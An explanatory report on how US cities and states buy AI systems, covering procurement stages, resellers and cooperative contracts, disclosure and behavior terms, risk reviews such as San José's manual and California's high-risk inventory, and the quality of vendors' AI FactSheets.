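# How City and State Procurement Rules Set Requirements for AI Behavior

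## How cities and states buy AI

Public procurement is the process by which a government buys goods and services from outside suppliers. US cities and states now use it to buy artificial intelligence, including chatbots that answer residents' questions, translation software, traffic management systems, tools for the police, and general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Few local governments build such systems themselves. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, conducted between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the seven cities had no capacity to develop their own AI.

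When a government buys an AI system, its contract can require the company to explain how it tested the system, prepare for failures, or deliver a system that behaves in a specified way. The government does not need a regulatory law to set these conditions, but they bind only the company that signs and end when the contract ends.

### The stages of a purchase

A purchase starts when an agency, such as a tax office or police department, identifies a need. If the sum is large enough, the agency works with the government's purchasing office to publish a solicitation, a public document that states what the government wants and how it will judge bids. Officials score the bids, negotiate with the leading bidder or bidders, and award a contract. The supplier delivers, the government accepts or rejects the delivery, and when the term ends the two sides renew the contract or let it lapse.

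A recent purchase in Massachusetts shows most of these steps. The state wanted a chat-based AI assistant for the more than 40,000 employees of its executive branch. It posted its request for quotes on 22 September 2025 and closed it on 17 October, according to HigherGov's summary, *RFQ 26-04261 for AI Assistant and Implementation Partner*. The state asked for a tool that could draft, summarize, analyze and translate text, along with staff training, single sign-on and a way to measure the tool's effect on productivity. Only companies already on one of two statewide contracts, ITS60 and ITS75, could bid.

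Evaluators usually compare bids using scorecards. A procurement specialist in one of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied described ten evaluators who each gave every bid between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. They then met, compared scores and invited their top three candidates to give live demonstrations. If a city does not ask about errors or bias in its solicitation, the scorecard has no line for them, and several city employees recalled that AI companies gave even basic information only when asked.

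Negotiation settles the price and the legal terms. *Massachusetts Launching ChatGPT Assistant Across Executive Branch* (Young, 2026) reports from the bidding documents that the winning bid included OpenAI's best and final offer of between $1.56 million and $3.36 million, depending on how many employees use the tool. One city official told Johnson and colleagues about negotiating indemnification, which determines who pays if someone sues the city because the system is biased. Support is also negotiable, and buyers can agree to too little. Another city had trouble reaching its supplier and discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

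Massachusetts named its "apparent successful bidder" on 27 January 2026 and announced the rollout on 13 February. Once a bidder is chosen, some cities require the city council to approve the contract, as they do for every procurement contract. Elsewhere the purchase goes ahead without any vote by elected officials.

After delivery, a government can require a system to pass an acceptance test before accepting or paying for it. This timing is awkward for AI because cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use a system behind the company's paywall. Before signing, evaluators may have seen only a live demonstration run by a salesperson. Massachusetts allowed up to six months for implementation and began with its own technology office before moving to other agencies.

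Its contract was to run for 24 months, with renewals by mutual agreement. Renewal is the buyer's next good opportunity to ask for different terms, and it can be years away. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Governments Should Purchase AI to Ensure Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Use* (2026) analyzed more than 1,000 state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that some span a decade or more. Employees in three roles told Johnson and colleagues that they regretted how they had negotiated a particular contract, because they saw the harm only once the system was in use.

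Many purchases skip part of this sequence. An agency may make a "sole-source" purchase, in which it approaches only one supplier on the grounds that no other can provide the product. Employees can often use a government purchasing card at their own discretion below a price limit that varies by city, and free tools may involve no purchase at all. One city's generative AI pilot cost it $5. In such cases nobody writes a solicitation or negotiates, and the city accepts the company's standard terms of use.

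The most important shortcut for large purchases is the cooperative contract. One government, or an association of governments, runs the competition and negotiates the terms, and others then buy under the same contract, which buyers also call "piggybacking". This saves months, but later buyers often accept the existing terms, even if they include no conditions on AI.

### Who has a contract with whom

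Up to five parties take part in a purchase. The agency will use the system. The purchasing office runs the competition and enforces the purchasing rules. The vendor is the company that signs the contract with the city or state. The model developer, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, trained the underlying AI model. A reseller, which sells other companies' software to governments, is often involved too. When a reseller signs the contract, it is the vendor.

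News of Massachusetts's rollout described a contract with OpenAI, but the state's own documents list Carahsoft, a reseller based in Virginia, as the successful bidder. Williamson County, Texas, bought a year of ChatGPT starting in October 2025. Community Impact (2025), a local news outlet, found from county documents that the service agreement was between the county and Carahsoft. The county's information chief told residents that under the enterprise license, whatever employees typed in would remain county property. That assurance depends on a service OpenAI runs, but the county's agreement was not with OpenAI.

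Carahsoft (2025) announced that the Texas Department of Information Resources had awarded a contract, through Carahsoft, for the products of Citibot, a company that makes chatbots for local governments. A Texas town that buys one of these chatbots relies on three parties: the state, which negotiated the cooperative contract; Carahsoft, the reseller that holds it; and Citibot, which makes the product. If Citibot runs its chatbot on another company's model, the town also relies on that model's developer. Such buying is routine. For the 2026/27 budget year, staff of the City of Sacramento recommended cooperative agreements with authorized resellers for the city's technology purchases.

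Resellers are popular because a government that uses them doesn't have to run a separate competition for each program. ITS75, one of the two contracts from which Massachusetts drew its bidders, covers nearly all software on the market, and Connecticut, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont may use it too. According to Massachusetts OSD's *Contract User Guide for ITS75* (2025), written by the state's central purchasing office, a reseller charges what it pays the software's publisher, plus or minus a fixed percentage. For a particular brand of software costing more than $5,000, a buyer must seek quotes from at least three of seven large resellers. The resellers then compete on price, since the buyer has already chosen the product.

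The guide also tells buyers to state on their purchase orders that the state's terms override any conflicting terms, including those an employee accepts by clicking a button. If the software's publisher wants the buyer to sign something, it must give the document to the reseller, which must include it in the quote. A government can therefore end up with two sets of obligations, one in its own conditions, which bind the reseller, and one in a license written by the publisher. A contract generally binds only those who sign it, so a city that wants a promise from the model developer must get the developer to sign or persuade the vendor to obtain the promise for it.

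The California Department of Technology's *Options for Acquiring GenAI Productivity Tools* (2025) listed several ways for state departments to buy AI. A department could use the state's existing contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies sell other developers' models as well as their own, so a department might use Anthropic's Claude under a contract with Amazon. A department could also choose a pre-approved product from an online state marketplace, use the state's software licensing program, or sign its own contract with a vendor or reseller.

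During 2026 the largest developers began to deal with states more directly. In June California announced an agreement with Anthropic that lets state agencies, cities and counties buy Claude at half price (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership*, 2026). Departments order it through a central state portal (California Department of Technology, *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership*, 2026). In September OpenAI extended its discounted federal offer to all state, local and tribal governments (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). Anthropic followed in October with a 40% discount for the same buyers, who can buy directly from the company (*Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels of government*, 2026). On 4 December OpenAI announced a statewide agreement for ChatGPT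 in California (*Expanding AI access for California's public servants*, 2026).

In these deals, a state negotiates directly with a model developer, which it does not do when buying through a reseller. The announcements focus on price, training and support, and include little about the conditions the states obtained in return. Massachusetts is also a reason to read them carefully, since a deal that officials present as one with a developer may formally go through a reseller.

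### Three kinds of term

The conditions that governments write for AI fall into three kinds. Disclosure terms require information. The best-known example is the AI FactSheet, a form on which the vendor describes its system, including its training data and measured performance. Polsky and Doty (2024), in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*, describe a standard contract addendum that obliges the vendor to complete the form and keep it accurate. (Doty worked for San José, the city that led the drafting.)

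Process terms require the buyer or the vendor to carry out a procedure. A California department that contracts directly with a vendor or reseller for a generative AI tool must first submit a risk assessment on state form 5305-F. Some city contracts require the vendor to draw up a plan for responding to AI incidents.

A behavior requirement specifies what the system itself must or must not do. Massachusetts said its assistant would work in a walled-off environment where employees' inputs do not train public AI models. If the contract contains that promise, it is a behavior requirement, though a modest one because it covers how data is handled and not how the model answers. A stricter requirement might be that translation software reach a stated accuracy on a sample of the agency's own letters.

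A translation purchase shows how disclosure, process and behavior requirements differ. Polsky and Doty describe an agency that was comparing translation products and asked one bidder for its accuracy figure. The bidder refused, saying the figure was proprietary. A disclosure term would have required the bidder to reveal the figure but not to supply accurate software, so a vendor that honestly reported a poor figure would have complied. A process term might have required the vendor to test the software but still allowed it to deliver a bad product. Only a behavior requirement would have entitled the agency to reject the software for translating badly, and the agency would have needed its own way to measure accuracy to enforce that requirement.

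### Why contract terms attract little notice

A city lawyer can introduce a requirement for AI by adding a paragraph to a contract template, while a bill goes through hearings, amendments and votes, with companies and campaigners watching. The Federation of American Scientists says one advantage of procurement is that contract language can bring concrete benefits without new AI legislation and with less political difficulty.

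All seven cities in the study by Johnson and colleagues had their own standard agreements for buying technology, and cities typically add new AI terms to such an agreement as an addendum. Few people read these documents, and outsiders cannot always get them. The researchers obtained some cities' documents only because interviewees supplied them, and when Young asked Massachusetts officials for the ChatGPT contract on the day of the announcement, they did not respond.

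Enforcement is also private. If a vendor breaks a term, the government that signed the contract can demand a repair, withhold payment or cancel, as far as the contract allows, or it can do nothing. Usually no regulator can step in, and residents harmed by the failure are not parties to the contract.

AI terms also make up a small share of contract provisions. In the contracts that the Federation of American Scientists analyzed, standard boilerplate made up 77% of the provisions, while transparency accounted for 5.3%, cybersecurity for 3.0%, and fairness and accountability for 2.4%. These are shares of provisions, so they don't show how many contracts had no such term, and one well-drafted clause may have more effect than ten vague ones. They do suggest that AI-specific conditions were still scarce in three states that buy a good deal of AI.

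### Where the current terms came from

Amsterdam provided an early model for turning AI ethics guidelines into contract clauses. By the late 2010s there were many such guidelines, and nearly all called for transparency without saying what suppliers had to do. According to *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*, the city began turning them into contract clauses in late 2019. It had standard clauses in 2020. Prinsen and Naves (2023) write in *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems* that the clauses require technical transparency, procedural transparency and explainability from suppliers.

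Amsterdam's clauses cover systems that may significantly affect residents, visitors or companies in the city. They apply however the supplier provides the system, according to webinar slides from the Public Buyers Community (2021), a European network for procurement officials, so a supplier could not avoid them by selling a subscription instead of a custom-built program. The city has used the clauses, including an article on audits, in at least one tender. According to CIDOB's *AI Contract clauses for the Procurement of European Public Authorities*, the later European model clauses for public buyers of AI build on Amsterdam's work.

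The push in the United States began in San José, California, where staff asked companies during 2023 how their AI products handled privacy and data, and found them hesitant to answer. Colleagues in other governments had the same complaint. San José called a meeting in the first week of November 2023, and the roughly 50 agencies that attended became the GovAI Coalition. On 13 March 2024 the coalition published its first templates for any government to copy, including the AI FactSheet, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. The reasoning was that a company can ignore one city's questions more easily than the same questions from hundreds of customers.

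By its own count, the GovAI Coalition had more than 150 member agencies that month and over 850 by August 2025. *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) reported more than 900 agencies and 3,000 individual members in April 2026, when San José's council voted unanimously to make the Coalition an independent non-profit. Membership is a poor measure of how much agencies use the Coalition's templates, however. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues interviewed planned to adopt only the parts that mattered most to them.

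In 2023, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-12-23, which told state agencies to adopt generative AI responsibly and study its risks. Guidelines for buying and using the technology followed, and a second order, N-5-26, addressed AI procurement in March 2026. The first order also led the California Department of Technology to build Poppy, an assistant it opened to all state departments in July 2026. The department's *Poppy* (2026) describes how the assistant gives employees access to several developers' models through one state-run platform.

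## Identifying AI purchases and assessing their impact

Before an agency writes a solicitation, it has to work out whether the product contains AI and, if so, how much scrutiny the purchase deserves. Vendors sell AI inside security cameras, video-call software and fraud checks, and the employee who places the order may not think of these as AI. If nobody recognizes a purchase as AI, the agency's contract terms for AI have no effect on it.

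### Spotting AI in a purchase

The City of San José's *AI Policy Manual*, a template that other governments can adapt, gives purchasing officers three questions to help them identify AI systems. Does the technology use data to provide predictions, recommendations, insights or decisions? Does it augment or replace human decision-making? Does the company's marketing use words such as "personalized", "tailored" and "adaptive"? If the answer to any of these is yes, the product may count as an AI system.

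An officer with no technical training can answer all three questions, and can answer the last from a product brochure. The questions are broad enough to cover ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet that uses data to predict next year's spending. The manual therefore makes a full review optional for some products, such as an accounting program that calculates taxes by fixed rules or the recommended videos on an agency's YouTube channel. It requires a full review for predictive policing, license plate readers, facial recognition and any system that automates a decision people would normally review.

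The manual also tells reviewers to look at consultants, because a firm hired to write a report may use AI to analyze the agency's data even if the agency has bought no software. Vendors can also add AI to a product the agency already has, so a new version or a change in what the product does can start a new review, but only if the vendor announces the change or an employee notices it.

### Purchases that escape review

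The interviews by Johnson and colleagues are the best evidence on how AI gets past reviewers. The researchers recruited cities through professional contacts and acknowledge that large cities are overrepresented. They recorded 23 hours of interviews, mostly with people in technology and innovation departments, and did not speak to vendors or residents.

Price limits account for many of the gaps. A procurement director said her city uses dollar value to decide which purchases are riskiest. But a free AI tool can do serious harm, unlike furniture or vehicles, where a costly mistake is usually a large purchase. One city employee used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent and could have exposed residents' information to the vendor. The technology director who described the incident said his department could see little of what other departments bought below the limit.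 In another interview, an employee said the city had never bought anything related to AI, but colleagues said it had.

Gifts can bypass review too. Johnson and colleagues cite the software company Palantir, which gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology free of charge.

Piggybacking on another government's contract has a similar effect. The GovAI Coalition (2025) counted more than 100 cooperative contracts that its members had submitted by August 2025. A city that uses one may benefit from the first buyer's review. But that buyer will have judged the product for its own purposes, and a chatbot that is safe for questions about park hours may not be safe for questions about eviction.

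AI is hardest to control when a vendor adds it under a contract the city has already signed. Interviewees from several cities told Johnson and colleagues that they had struggled to disable AI features added to software their staff depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Video-call services are fairly easy to replace, but a city can't drop its email or payroll system over one unwanted feature.

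Researchers conclude from interviews that most AI reaches cities without a formal solicitation. The true share is uncertain because this conclusion is not based on a count of purchases. Most proposed reforms target solicitations and negotiated contracts, so they miss AI acquired without a solicitation.

Some cities have responded by reviewing requests regardless of price. One sends anything that involves a vendor, including donations, through its central purchasing office. Another requires employees to open a ticket with the technology department for any new software. A third built its AI review into its existing online purchasing system, and an analyst there was fairly confident of catching any AI that came through it. Three of the seven cities had a separate AI review by the time of the interviews. None of these arrangements stops an employee from opening a free chatbot in a browser, because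 that involves no request.

### What counts as high-risk

Agencies cannot study every system closely, so they sort systems by risk. One reviewer told Johnson and colleagues that the aim was to decide whether a system needed "a really quick look" or a large share of the team's time. Governments set different thresholds, so a system that gets a quick look from one can get a longer review from another.

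Reviewers using the San José manual estimate a system's risk from whether people can opt out of it and how badly it could harm them. To judge the harm, they consider what the system produces, how closely people oversee it, what part of life it affects, how long the effect lasts and whether it is reversible. They then place the system in one of three tiers.

Low-risk systems are optional to use, only provide information, and have short-lived, reversible effects. Medium-risk systems use information about identifiable people but leave the final decision to a human. High-risk systems may affect rights or safety, often with little human oversight and no way to opt out. A reviewer who is unsure is supposed to choose the higher tier and conduct a full review.

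California's reporting law has one threshold: whether an automated decision system is high-risk. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines an automated decision system as one that uses AI, statistics or data analysis to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces human judgment and materially affects people. The system is high-risk if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. The law's examples are decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

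In the San José manual, a model that evaluates loan applications is medium-risk if human loan officers make the final decision. A California state agency would have to report the same model as high-risk, because the law covers even systems that only assist credit decisions. The department's examples of high-risk systems include a tool that ranks résumés for a state employee, who then decides which applicants to reject.

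The two approaches rest on different assumptions about how much protection a human reviewer provides. California's wording makes sense if officials with hundreds of files tend to accept whatever score they see, and the manual's approach does if reviewers actually overrule the software. The manual's approach also keeps the top tier small enough to be useful. Medium-risk systems still get a full review under the manual, which narrows the practical difference, but a high-risk label makes public consultation and a vote by elected officials more likely.

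The manual can also be stricter than California's definition. It treats software that creates realistic fake video or audio as high-risk. California's definition would normally exclude such software because it produces no score or recommendation that helps an official make a decision about someone.

California departments must also use a separate definition of high-risk generative AI. A department that has submitted the state's generative AI risk assessment (form 5305-F) for a system must still report that system to the inventory if it meets the reporting law's definition.

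### California's high-risk inventory

Assembly Bill 302, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2023, requires the California Department of Technology to compile a yearly inventory of every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose to buy. What the inventory includes depends heavily on how people apply the definition of a high-risk system. For each system, the inventory must describe the data used, among other things. The law does not cover the courts, the Legislature, the University of California or most state boards.

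For the first inventory of high-risk systems, the California Department of Technology contacted 204 agencies. None of the 198 that replied reported having one, according to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). The agencies had worked from a definition printed on the form. In its guidance, the department told anyone who needed help interpreting the law to contact their own lawyers.

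The corrections department and the Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, were among those that replied. *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*, a 2026 article by Khari Johnson for the news outlet CalMatters, reports that the corrections department had used a risk assessment tool called COMPAS for at least ten years. The employment department had used a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year's Day in 2020.

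The empty inventory also seemed inconsistent with the state's own cost estimates. In 2024 a legislator had proposed requiring agencies to assess the risks of algorithms that make consequential decisions about people. Legislative staff estimated that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. CalMatters (2025) cited that estimate and asked how the bill could cost so much if the state had no such systems.

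The second inventory came out in June 2026 and listed six systems in use. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) also describes what each agency does to check its system for errors and bias:

| System | What it does | Checks on accuracy or bias that the agency reported |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (corrections) | Uses interviews and other information to recommend rehabilitation programs | Periodic validation studies by independent researchers |
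| California Static Risk Assessment (corrections) | Predicts from age, gender and criminal history whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release | The University of California, Irvine, revalidated the automated scoring |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System (corrections) | Recommends responses to parole violations and whether to end parole | Staff test that the recommendations follow the rules and monitor how often officers override them |
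| Proctorio (California State University) | Flags possible cheating in remote exams | None listed |
| Turnitin AI detector (California State University) | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's work | None listed |
| Thomson Reuters UI Fraud Detect (employment) | Rates the fraud risk of unemployment claims | Internal reviews; monitoring of false positives with the vendor |

Checks on the Turnitin detector are missing even though the university's own entry mentions outside studies that found false positives, especially for writing by non-native English speakers. The university relies on teacher training, human review and a right of appeal.

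The inventory also lists an image analyzer that the cannabis regulator was developing, and a discontinued university experiment that used a customized chatbot to screen job applications.

Khari Johnson reports that the technology department attributed the longer list to a more thorough evaluation of the agencies' answers, but this can explain only part of the increase. The department interviewed the agencies that had reported high-risk systems and asked whether the AI features were switched on, whether the output affected people and how staff used it. These interviews could confirm a system or remove it from the list, but they could not uncover one at an agency that had reported nothing. The department also let agencies add systems after the deadline, and press attention to the corrections and employment systems in 2025 may also have contributed to the increase.

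Six agencies withdrew seven systems after reconsidering them, and the technology department agreed with every withdrawal. Most of the reasons look sound. For example, the transportation department's traffic research tools do not make decisions about individuals. The California Science Center withdrew a security camera system because its AI features were switched off and the center had no plans to use them. But the center could turn them on later without making another purchase, and procurement staff might never find out.

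Each agency still decides whether a system is high-risk, so six is a minimum. Khari Johnson notes that the inventory also leaves out the state's generative AI pilots, including the Poppy assistant. Some of these may not meet the legal definition, since a tool that drafts memos does not normally score people. The exemption for courts is a clearer gap, because courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties have begun testing an AI tool that drafts orders and research memos.

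### Who has the time and authority to review

City employees told Johnson and colleagues that they often didn't know what to ask. "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI," one procurement specialist said. Another participant's team bought a chatbot service without discussing with the vendor whether it might give false answers. Staff in small cities were less likely to know of colleagues elsewhere who could help.

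Asking vendors better questions solved only part of the problem. A privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for performance figures but had nobody who could judge whether an error rate was acceptable. She and others wanted clear thresholds, which the existing templates, by design, leave each city to set. Several wanted an outside body to vet products so that every city would not have to judge the same product alone.

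States report similar shortages. *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a November survey of 33 states and territories by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO). Of those that answered, 97% said they had an AI policy or guidance, and 83% said they had a process for agencies to submit proposed AI uses for review.

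Resources for those processes are limited. Three-quarters of respondents named insufficient staffing as one of their biggest challenges, and 56% said their state had no dedicated AI budget. Only 44% had sole authority to set statewide AI policies and standards, and another 16% shared it. Just over half could enforce compliance. Most respondents (76%) were the first to hold their role in its current form.

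NASCIO represents state technology leaders, and its recommendation that AI officers receive full authority would benefit its own members. The figures still matter because in nearly half of these governments, the official in charge of AI may be able to tell an agency that it skipped a required review but not make the agency do one.

### Working through an impact assessment

An impact assessment is the main tool for reviewing a system closely. In the San José manual, the assessment starts with a risk analysis by the agency's chief AI officer or an equivalent official. If the system needs a full review, the department requesting the system completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment Form and the vendor completes an AI FactSheet.

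California's unemployment fraud system is a useful test case for San José's form. The employment department's inventory entry answers many of the same questions, although the department did not complete the form itself.

The department begins the form by describing the task, how staff do it now, why it wants to automate the work and what alternatives it considered. The employment department wanted to identify risky claims and request more information from the people who filed them. It described the alternative, checking claims by hand or with older tools, as labor-intensive.

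This stage is the best time to decide against using AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many state leaders plan how to implement AI without first asking whether they should use it. California's inventory partly supports this claim. The cannabis regulator considered no other automated system for judging whether packaging appeals to children, and it researched only which products could analyze images. State regulations had already settled whether to use the static risk score in prisons by requiring the assessment.

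The next questions are about the vendor, including how the agency can test the system before using it. The employment department's entry covers only monitoring. Staff work with the vendor to adjust the models and track false positives, the quality of data matches and the outcomes of cases. The entry gives no figures, so a reader cannot tell how often the system flags honest claims.

The department must then explain how people will know they are dealing with an AI system, how outside auditors could examine its data, and how someone could correct an error. Unemployment claimants can submit documents and, if the department finds them ineligible, appeal to an administrative law judge. The appeal can correct an error, but a person whose payments have stopped may need the money before a judge hears the case.

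Some appeal processes are much weaker. A prisoner who disputes an automated static risk score must appeal to the county that reported the criminal record, because the corrections department cannot change the score. People with the highest score, 5, cannot join the state's community reentry programs and face closer supervision on parole.

The questions on equity cover which groups the system affects, whether it could affect their rights, health or finances, and what might happen if it is inaccurate. A fraud-detection system affects people's finances. The 2020 pause in benefits for 600,000 people shows that an assessment should estimate both how often the system makes mistakes and how many people a single failure could affect.

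The department chooses from four descriptions of human oversight: the system runs without human intervention, runs with occasional reviews afterward, runs while allowing a person to override any action, or only makes recommendations. The employment department says people review all of its system's output. Each agency also reports on the form which staff will operate its system, how it will train them and how it would keep the service going if the AI failed.

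The remaining questions cover accessibility and responsibility. The department explains how the product works with screen readers and other assistive technology, and how people with disabilities can give feedback. It also names who is accountable if the system fails and who has the authority to stop it.

If the system poses a significant risk or attracts strong public interest, the manual calls for outreach to the people it would affect. The AI officer and the cybersecurity office then approve the proposal, reject it or send it back for changes, and some proposals go on to the city council. After approval, the agency publishes the impact assessment and the AI FactSheet, adds the system to a public inventory and trains staff. For riskier systems, the department files a yearly report, usually one or two pages long, on performance and future plans.

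### From assessment to contract

An assessment can influence a contract only if it comes early enough. Johnson and colleagues found that some cities could assess a project from a statement of its purpose, before choosing a product. Others used forms that required details of a specific system, including its performance. An early assessment can shape the solicitation but relies on guesses about accuracy. A later one can draw on better information, but by then the agency may have a favorite bidder and a deadline. For a high-risk purchase, it makes sense to do a short assessment before the solicitation and a full one before the contract is signed.

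Some cities used their assessments to ask vendors for specific changes to a system's design. In one city, a high-risk rating led to further assessment, rules for staff use, additional reporting and regular monitoring. But in many others, the assessment had "no immediate outcome". Staff were encouraged to manage the risks they had found but were not required to change the purchase.

Whether a city stopped a purchase often depended on the reviewer's authority. One technology leader in the study, identified by the pseudonym Rebecca, worked in a city whose council required an AI review before a purchase could be approved. When a vendor refused to give her basic performance information, she stopped the purchase. Reviewers in other cities had no such power, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

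A department could turn several of the issues raised in the San José form into contract terms. If it cannot say how it will test the system before launch, it can make an acceptance test a condition of payment. If it doesn't know how an auditor would examine the system's data, it can require access. But the form has no passing score, and the manual leaves approval to the reviewers' judgment, so a department could admit that it has no backup for a system that thousands of people depend on and still receive approval.

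California's generative AI risk assessment raises the same problem. The cannabis regulator completed one for its image analyzer, which uses an OpenAI model. The California Department of Technology reviewed the assessment and lists the project's safeguards. The regulator compared the system's results on hundreds of images with those of its inspectors and found them "very comparable". It also arranged for the system to store no images, planned quarterly checks for errors and changes in the model's behavior, and gave businesses an email address for requesting a human review.

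These precautions are sensible, but the regulator carries them all out itself. The inventory mentions no duty on OpenAI or a reseller to keep the model's accuracy at the level the regulator measured, or to give notice before changing the model. Across all eight systems, the only safeguard the inventory describes as a contractual duty is that Proctorio and Turnitin must follow the university's data protection standards.

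## Getting usable information from vendors

Before a purchase, reviewers depend on vendors for most of what they know about a system, including how often it makes mistakes. Vendors fill out the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet in open text boxes, so they decide how much detail to give, and many give very little.

### What the AI FactSheet covers

The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* has 23 boxes, including those for the names of the vendor and the system. The Coalition's newer *FactSheet for AI Systems* adds a box on data protection.

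The vendor first answers questions about the system's purpose. It lists each thing the system does, the settings a customer can change and the default for each. It also names the field the system is for and describes the inputs and outputs. The defaults are worth reading closely because staff may never change them.

Under "training data," the vendor explains how it trained the system, what data it used, how often it adds more, and whether it obtained all the data legally. It also describes the test data, the type of model, and the update procedure, including whether customers can stay on an older version. If they can't, a city may end up using a different model from the one it tested.

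In the performance box, the vendor states which metrics it uses, how well the system currently scores, and how a customer can monitor it in use. The vendor must also say what biases the tool exhibits, a wording that makes it harder to answer "none." A later question is whether the vendor or an independent party has studied the system's bias or accuracy, and whether the agency can read the study.

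The robustness questions cover how the system handles unusual inputs and whether staff corrections feed back into it. The vendor also describes the conditions in which the system works best and worst and the errors it can make, such as hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact). The remaining questions cover governance: local rules, security certifications, monitoring, accessibility for people with disabilities, how an agency can report problems, and the vendor's responsible AI policy.

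The older form comes with sample answers from a fictitious company that sells software for identifying sounds. Most are good. The company names its training dataset, gives three performance figures, and admits that voice and music dominate the data and that nobody has evaluated the resulting bias. But when asked how a city can report bias or poor performance, it describes a web portal showing the system's effect on "transit performance", which has nothing to do with identifying sounds. Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems*, signed in March 2025, repeats this answer word for word. This small mistake suggests that irrelevant answers can easily go unnoticed when people check only whether each field has been filled in.

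### Useful and empty answers

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) collects answers from vendors. Asked about training data, a company that sells software for detecting objects on city streets wrote that it had built its datasets from in-house and commercial sources using "proprietary methods", and that it exceeded industry standards. A buyer cannot tell from this answer whether the images came from a city like its own, or whether any showed streets at night or in snow.

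A company selling a chatbot for residents gave a more useful answer. It said it trains the system on information that its government customers have published on their websites. A buyer can infer that outdated web pages may lead to outdated answers, and can ask which governments supplied the pages. A maker of writing software was even more specific, saying it trains on a random sample of text from free individual accounts after removing identifying details. A city can learn from this that an employee who drafts letters on a free account may be supplying training data.

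The vendor of a chatbot for office staff wrote that its product "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests", but gave no figure and did not describe the tests. Another vendor reported that 79.5% of its chatbot's answers were correct and addressed the question, against a target of 90%. The second vendor did not describe its test questions either, but its figure is much more useful because the buyer knows to expect about one unsatisfactory answer in five.

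The City of San José's FactSheet for its own translation system, which uses Google's technology, shows how useful a few numbers can be. It reports results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a machine's translation matches a human one. The system scored 74.37 from English to Vietnamese but only 34.13 from Vietnamese to English. BLEU scores for different languages are not strictly comparable, but a gap this wide is worth asking about. The lower score applies to requests that residents write in Vietnamese and staff read in English.

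### What 39 completed forms contained

To find out how typical such answers were, Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the Coalition by October 2025, and interviewed ten people from public agencies and nine from vendors. Two researchers scored the forms separately, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, and then settled their disagreements. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, 2 meant partial disclosure and 3 meant substantive disclosure.

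Vendors did best on intended use and its limits, where 16 of the 39 received the top score. On training data, seven received the top score, ten the middle one and 22 the lowest. Answers on governance were also poor. Many vendors left the box about their responsible AI strategy blank, supplied a broken link or wrote that the work was "in progress".

Twenty-one vendors reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a metric without giving a number. (The paper gives both 21 and 22 as the number of vendors with the lowest score on evaluation, but the difference does not affect the finding.) No vendor received the top score for performance. None of the vendors that gave figures used a publicly available dataset, so a city could not compare two products by their reported accuracy. Some vendors cited business benefits instead. One claimed a 70 to 90 percent reduction in the time needed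 to write a report, which does not measure errors in the reports.

The study scored vendors' disclosures but did not test their systems, so the scores don't show how well the software works. The scores also depend on judgment, because the researchers had to decide which FactSheet questions matched each part of the rubric. They were experts in AI evaluation, and a purchasing officer would probably have learned less from the same answers.

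The sample is also unusual because these vendors had chosen to take part in the GovAI Coalition. Companies joining its registry could pledge on its *General Vendor Information* form to complete and maintain FactSheets for the AI they sold to governments. Vendors outside the Coalition may be less forthcoming. But the Coalition publishes many of the forms, and a company might reveal more in a private bid. It is therefore unclear whether vendors in general are more or less open than the study suggests.

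A separate review of companies that sell technology to schools suggests that the problem extends beyond one form. *Opening the Book*, from the Center for Democracy & Technology, set out eight elements of transparency for school products that use AI. The Center examined public information from more than 100 such companies and found little transparency on average.

One exception is the City of San José's review of a system that predicts bus arrival times. The review was accompanied by the *Vendor FactSheet for Algorithmic Systems*, an earlier version of the form. The city approved the system because it had reduced travel times, its training data had minimal bias and staff could see performance figures in real time. The city could also measure the main benefit itself by timing buses before and after the change. Few vendors of chatbots or writing tools can offer such a simple measure.

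### Why vendors hold back

Several vendors in the study described the FactSheet as a chance to promote their products. The Coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, which gives small companies a cheap way to reach customers. Some buyers encourage the sales pitch. A finance specialist in a small city said they did not care about the programming, only "how does it solve the problem?"

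Vendors also feared that their answers would become public. Anyone, including a competitor, can request government documents under public records laws. "What you're putting in could get right into your competitor's hands," said the head of a one-person company. Vendors were especially protective of their methods, such as the instructions they write for a language model or the way they adapt it to a task. Small firms without lawyers found it hard to judge what was safe to disclose.

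Many vendors don't have the information. A company that builds its product on a model such as GPT-4 usually cannot see what data the developer trained it on or what licenses cover that data. Some vendors used the FactSheet to state the limits of their responsibility, writing that performance depended on the customer's data or instructions. Others presented themselves as integrators who had assembled a product from other companies' parts. Several suggested adding standard answers for the most common models, since "everyone is using GPT". Kuehnert and colleagues don't describe any vendor getting the missing answer from the model developer.

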